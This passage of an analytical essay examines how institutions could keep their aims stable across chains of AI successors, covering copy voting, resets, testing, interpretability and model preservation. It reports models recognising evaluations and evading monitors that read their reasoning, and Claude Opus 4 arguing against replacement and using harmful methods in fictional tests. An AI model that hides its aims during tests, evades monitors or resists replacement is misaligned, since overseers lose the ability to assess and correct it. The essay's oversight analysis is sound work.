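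This works because a bit has only two possible values, so a small disturbance either flips it or leaves no trace, whereas a story can change gradually. The copies must also fail independently, so the company shouldn't keep them all in one building.

A charity can also preserve the exact words of its charter, but once its founders die, it can't consult them about cases the charter doesn't cover. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about the Bible, whose writers left no record of what they would have thought about later technologies. A model could discuss hundreds of difficult cases with the founders while they were alive and answer questions on their behalf afterwards. The long dispute between Princeton and the Robertson family was partly about what two donors had meant, and a stored model that both sides trusted might have settled that question quickly.

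### Old aims in a new world

Error correction guarantees that the computer runs the same model as before, but not that the model will draw the right conclusion about something new. Suppose the founder of the charity for farmers stored a model in 2026 that understood perfectly whom she wanted to help. By 2060, most food comes from factories, and the families who used to farm live on rent from solar panels. The model has to decide whether they still count as farmers, and it can't decide well without learning how they live.

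Learning might change a model's aims as well as its knowledge. If an AI kept its aims in a separate component, new facts wouldn't affect them. People don't seem to work that way, since their values are spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI is similar, new experience could shift its aims even when every calculation is correct. The meaning of an aim also depends on the concepts the founder used to express it, so it changes if those concepts change.

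Finnveden and colleagues propose starting fresh copies of the original model whenever an important question arises. Each copy learns only what it needs for that question. The copies get the facts and arguments in different orders, and some advise on how to brief the rest. Then they compare their conclusions.

The copies would look for signs of drift. A better-informed copy might want something that plainly contradicts what the original said. A less-informed copy, given an honest summary of the better-informed one's plans, might be sure those plans break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the conclusion might depend on which argument a copy heard first, even though the copies themselves would consider the order irrelevant. If the copies couldn't resolve a disagreement, a cautious institution could choose a mediocre option that nobody considers disastrous and keep its models away from the question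 in future.

The briefing is a weak point in this arrangement. In 2060, most of what a model from 2026 knows about the world would come from its successors or from records they helped write. To get its approval, the successors could describe the families on solar rent as struggling farmers or as comfortable landlords. Briefings that presented the facts in different orders would not reveal a fact that all of them left out. A human founder who came back after 34 years would have the same difficulty if the current director arranged all her meetings.

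The old model may also be unable to follow its successor's work, even if the briefing is honest. The proposal assumes that testers are usually about as capable as the model they test, which would be true if the institution stopped improving its AI. If the institution kept improving it, the proposal would rely on small steps and teams of testers, much like Clymer's chain. At the pace at which Anthropic's models have improved, a restored predecessor might soon understand the work no better than a person would.

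### Resetting a model

For routine work, a developer can often reset a model so that nothing it hears changes it permanently. A model that answers customers' questions, for example, could return every evening to a state its testers know well. Employers cannot do this with staff, who learn bad habits as well as good ones from their colleagues.

Research is harder because it takes long experience. Finnveden and colleagues propose that testers look for the smallest change that gives a trusted model the skill it needs. Copies with less exposure to the subject would then supervise that model and would have to approve every new idea or design. They would only need to judge whether an idea could do serious harm, not whether it was the best one available.

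A reset removes good lessons along with bad ones. If the charity's model discovered in March that farmers were selling their cows to repay loans, a reset to January would restore its earlier belief that repayment means success. Someone would have to decide which lessons to keep, and that decision can introduce new errors. Finnveden and colleagues point out that frequent resets, and some kinds of testing, would be seriously wrong if anyone did them to human minds. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, though what harms them could be very different from what harms humans.

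### Voting among copies

A developer can put the same question to many copies of a model, which is easier than finding as many qualified board members. If each of 11 copies independently has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong answer, a majority will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

Now suppose that half of those errors come from a fault in the original model, so that every copy misunderstands the same 10% of questions in the same way. The rest of their errors are independent. Each copy is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 10% of the time, and adding more copies would not bring that below 10%.

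Finnveden and colleagues recommend votes only for effectively random drift, and would give the copies slightly different backgrounds. This helps if a particular experience has caused one copy to drift, but it doesn't correct faults the model had before the copies separated. Disagreement among the copies is therefore more informative than agreement. If three of the 11 object to a new successor, the developer has a reason to investigate, while a unanimous vote might come from a shared blind spot. A human board has fewer votes, but its members have more varied backgrounds.

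### Tests that a model recognizes

A board might interview a candidate for director three times before appointing her, but a developer can place a new model in a simulated crisis, offer it a bribe, let it discover a colleague's fraud, and repeat these tests a thousand times with small changes. Finnveden and colleagues illustrate how much this could reveal by imagining a person whom testers could copy digitally. The testers could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, some under great stress and some in calm, and look for signs of lying in the simulated brains. They would probably come to know the person's motives very well.

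The method is much weaker if the model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released in November, provides a recent example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

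GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. This would suggest that little went wrong in the handoff, unless the newer model recognizes more of the tests, which could hide a decline in alignment. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, had similarly concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment, according to Transformer. The model also wrote down less of its thinking than earlier models did, so it may have recognized more tests than it mentioned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

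Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has bad aims. A model with good aims always passes a certain test. One with bad aims fails 90% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test and always passes if it does. If it never recognizes the test, a pass lowers the chance of bad aims from 20% to about 2%. If it has an 80% chance of recognizing the test, a pass lowers it only to about 17%.

A job candidate always knows when they are being interviewed, and a model may also recognize when it is being tested. Boards deal with this by asking people who have seen the candidate's everyday work. A developer cannot do this for a model that nobody has used yet, though it can release the model to a few users first. A model's awareness of tests therefore removes much of the advantage that simulations would otherwise give developers over boards. It leaves developers worse off than boards mainly if developers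 trust a thousand simulated crises more than a board trusts three interviews.

Developers can make the tests harder to recognize. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that it was being tested, Anthropic said its test scenarios needed to be more realistic, according to Futurism. Finnveden and colleagues think testers as capable as the model would know which details gave the test away and could remove them. The goal would be to keep the model unsure whether it was being tested, so that a model with bad aims could never safely act on them.

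Some situations can't be simulated. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but finding the two primes from their product can be practically impossible. A model could behave well until someone shows it the factors of a particular number, which it could check instantly but its testers could never have produced. Testers would have similar difficulty faking several years of real events if a model's plan depended on them. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a model whenever it met such an input.

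The other answer is to look inside the model. If testers understood its internal calculations well enough, they could see whether it was trying to work out if a situation was real, or make it believe the situation was real. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra make this more urgent, and OpenAI says they show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Companies mostly choose models for being useful, but Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that chose them partly for being easy to understand would more likely than not achieve a high degree of transparency. They expect that AI could eventually do most of the inspection.

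### Retired models in practice

Developers have begun to preserve old models, though not to judge new ones. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses extensively within the company for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences about future models, but does not promise to act on them. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

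In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and it has a newsletter for its essays. In its interview, the model said it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic does not promise the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. On its *Model deprecations* page, the company says only that it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

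Anthropic gives several reasons for these measures, including research, users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It preferred ethical methods but resorted to harmful ones when the scenario left it no others. A model that expects to be stored might have less reason to resist replacement.

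The same finding is a reason for caution about using old models to judge their successors. A retired director who still wants her job is a poor judge of her replacement, and a restored model that would rather have stayed in service might find fault with any successor. A developer could reduce this problem by telling the old model that a negative verdict would not return it to service, but only if the model believed this.

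The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does, which matters for a long chain of successors. A charity's charter usually survives in a public archive after the charity has closed. But the weights of these models will probably still exist in ten years, so if developers eventually learn how to use an old model to check a new one, Anthropic at least will have some old models.

### Whether drift can be good

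A chain with perfect storage and reliable judges could keep its founder's aims indefinitely, including the mistaken ones. If a model trained to carry out Stephen Girard's wishes had run his school without drift, the school would still exclude black children. The formula used earlier would even count their admission as an error, because it measures only distance from the original aims.

The best argument for stability is that some changes can't be undone. A society might want to permanently rule out slavery or the use of weapons that could destroy civilization, because even one lapse would be too many. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society that allows every kind of change also allows a regime that would end all further change. If each handoff had a 1% chance of putting such a regime in power, the cumulative chance would reach about 95% after 300 handoffs, or 50 years at one every two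 months. Some stability may therefore be necessary to keep further change possible.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AIs that change their values in response to good moral arguments. The blogger's reasons are that AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and that current human values probably contain serious errors that nobody has noticed yet.

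An example from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, shows how much could depend on one such error. On one theory, a world's value is its total well-being. On another, it is the sum of how far each life's well-being is above or below a set level. A world of a thousand lives with a well-being of 2 each is worth 2,000 on the first theory. If the level is 5, it is worth −3,000 on the second, because each life falls short by 3. If the second theory is correct, an institution that stayed perfectly faithful to the first and filled the galaxy with such lives would have caused a catastrophe.

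Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. If both guesses are right, people who keep control and carry on much as they do now would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value. This will alarm only readers who judge the future by how close it comes to the best possible. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster could accept a fairly good world, and would worry more about what AIs might do in pursuit of a perfect one.

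The essay sets demanding conditions for the handoff. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and should see them make good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. The AIs should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and should sometimes hold moral views that people don't. The last condition makes sense for an AI that is supposed to discover our mistakes, but it is hard to tell whether such an AI has improved its values by reflection or drifted, since in either case it will disagree with us and may be able to explain why.

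If the fresh copies described earlier heard the arguments in different orders and all reached the same new conclusion, the change would look more like the result of reasoning than of accident. But a bias in the original model would also lead them all to the same conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers on whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best people. That would be useful evidence, although it again requires judges to assess somebody more capable than themselves.

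Refusing to let AIs reflect also has a downside. If careful reasoning tends to lead every AI to similar moral conclusions, an institution that wants to keep very different values may have to stop its AIs from thinking about philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this could work, and hope that few institutions would choose it. In the most extreme version, the institution would also halt technological progress to prevent any situation its founders had not considered.

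### Stability against everything except endorsed change

Finnveden and colleagues find a middle position plausible, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few it has endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Many charities already have a rule like this. A charter might say that the charity lends to farmers, and that the board can choose other borrowers by a two-thirds vote after consulting the people the charity serves. A decision to lend to shopkeepers under this rule is a deliberate change, while a gradual shift toward them because they repay more reliably is drift.

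This would also make a stored predecessor's job easier, because it would only have to check whether each change had followed the approved procedure, not whether a successor's values were right or matched its own. The institution could start with modest protection for a few decades and add more as it became surer of its values, instead of settling everything at the beginning.

But the procedure needs interpretation as much as any other aim. A vote means little if a persuasive model has written everything the voters read, and what is called reflection can be drift. Who gets to vote might be the hardest question. Bentham's Bulldog considers political rights for AIs one of the more promising routes to a handoff because AIs could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. If AIs could vote, a developer running a million copies of one model could outvote a city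 of 900,000 people, and every copy might have the same blind spots.
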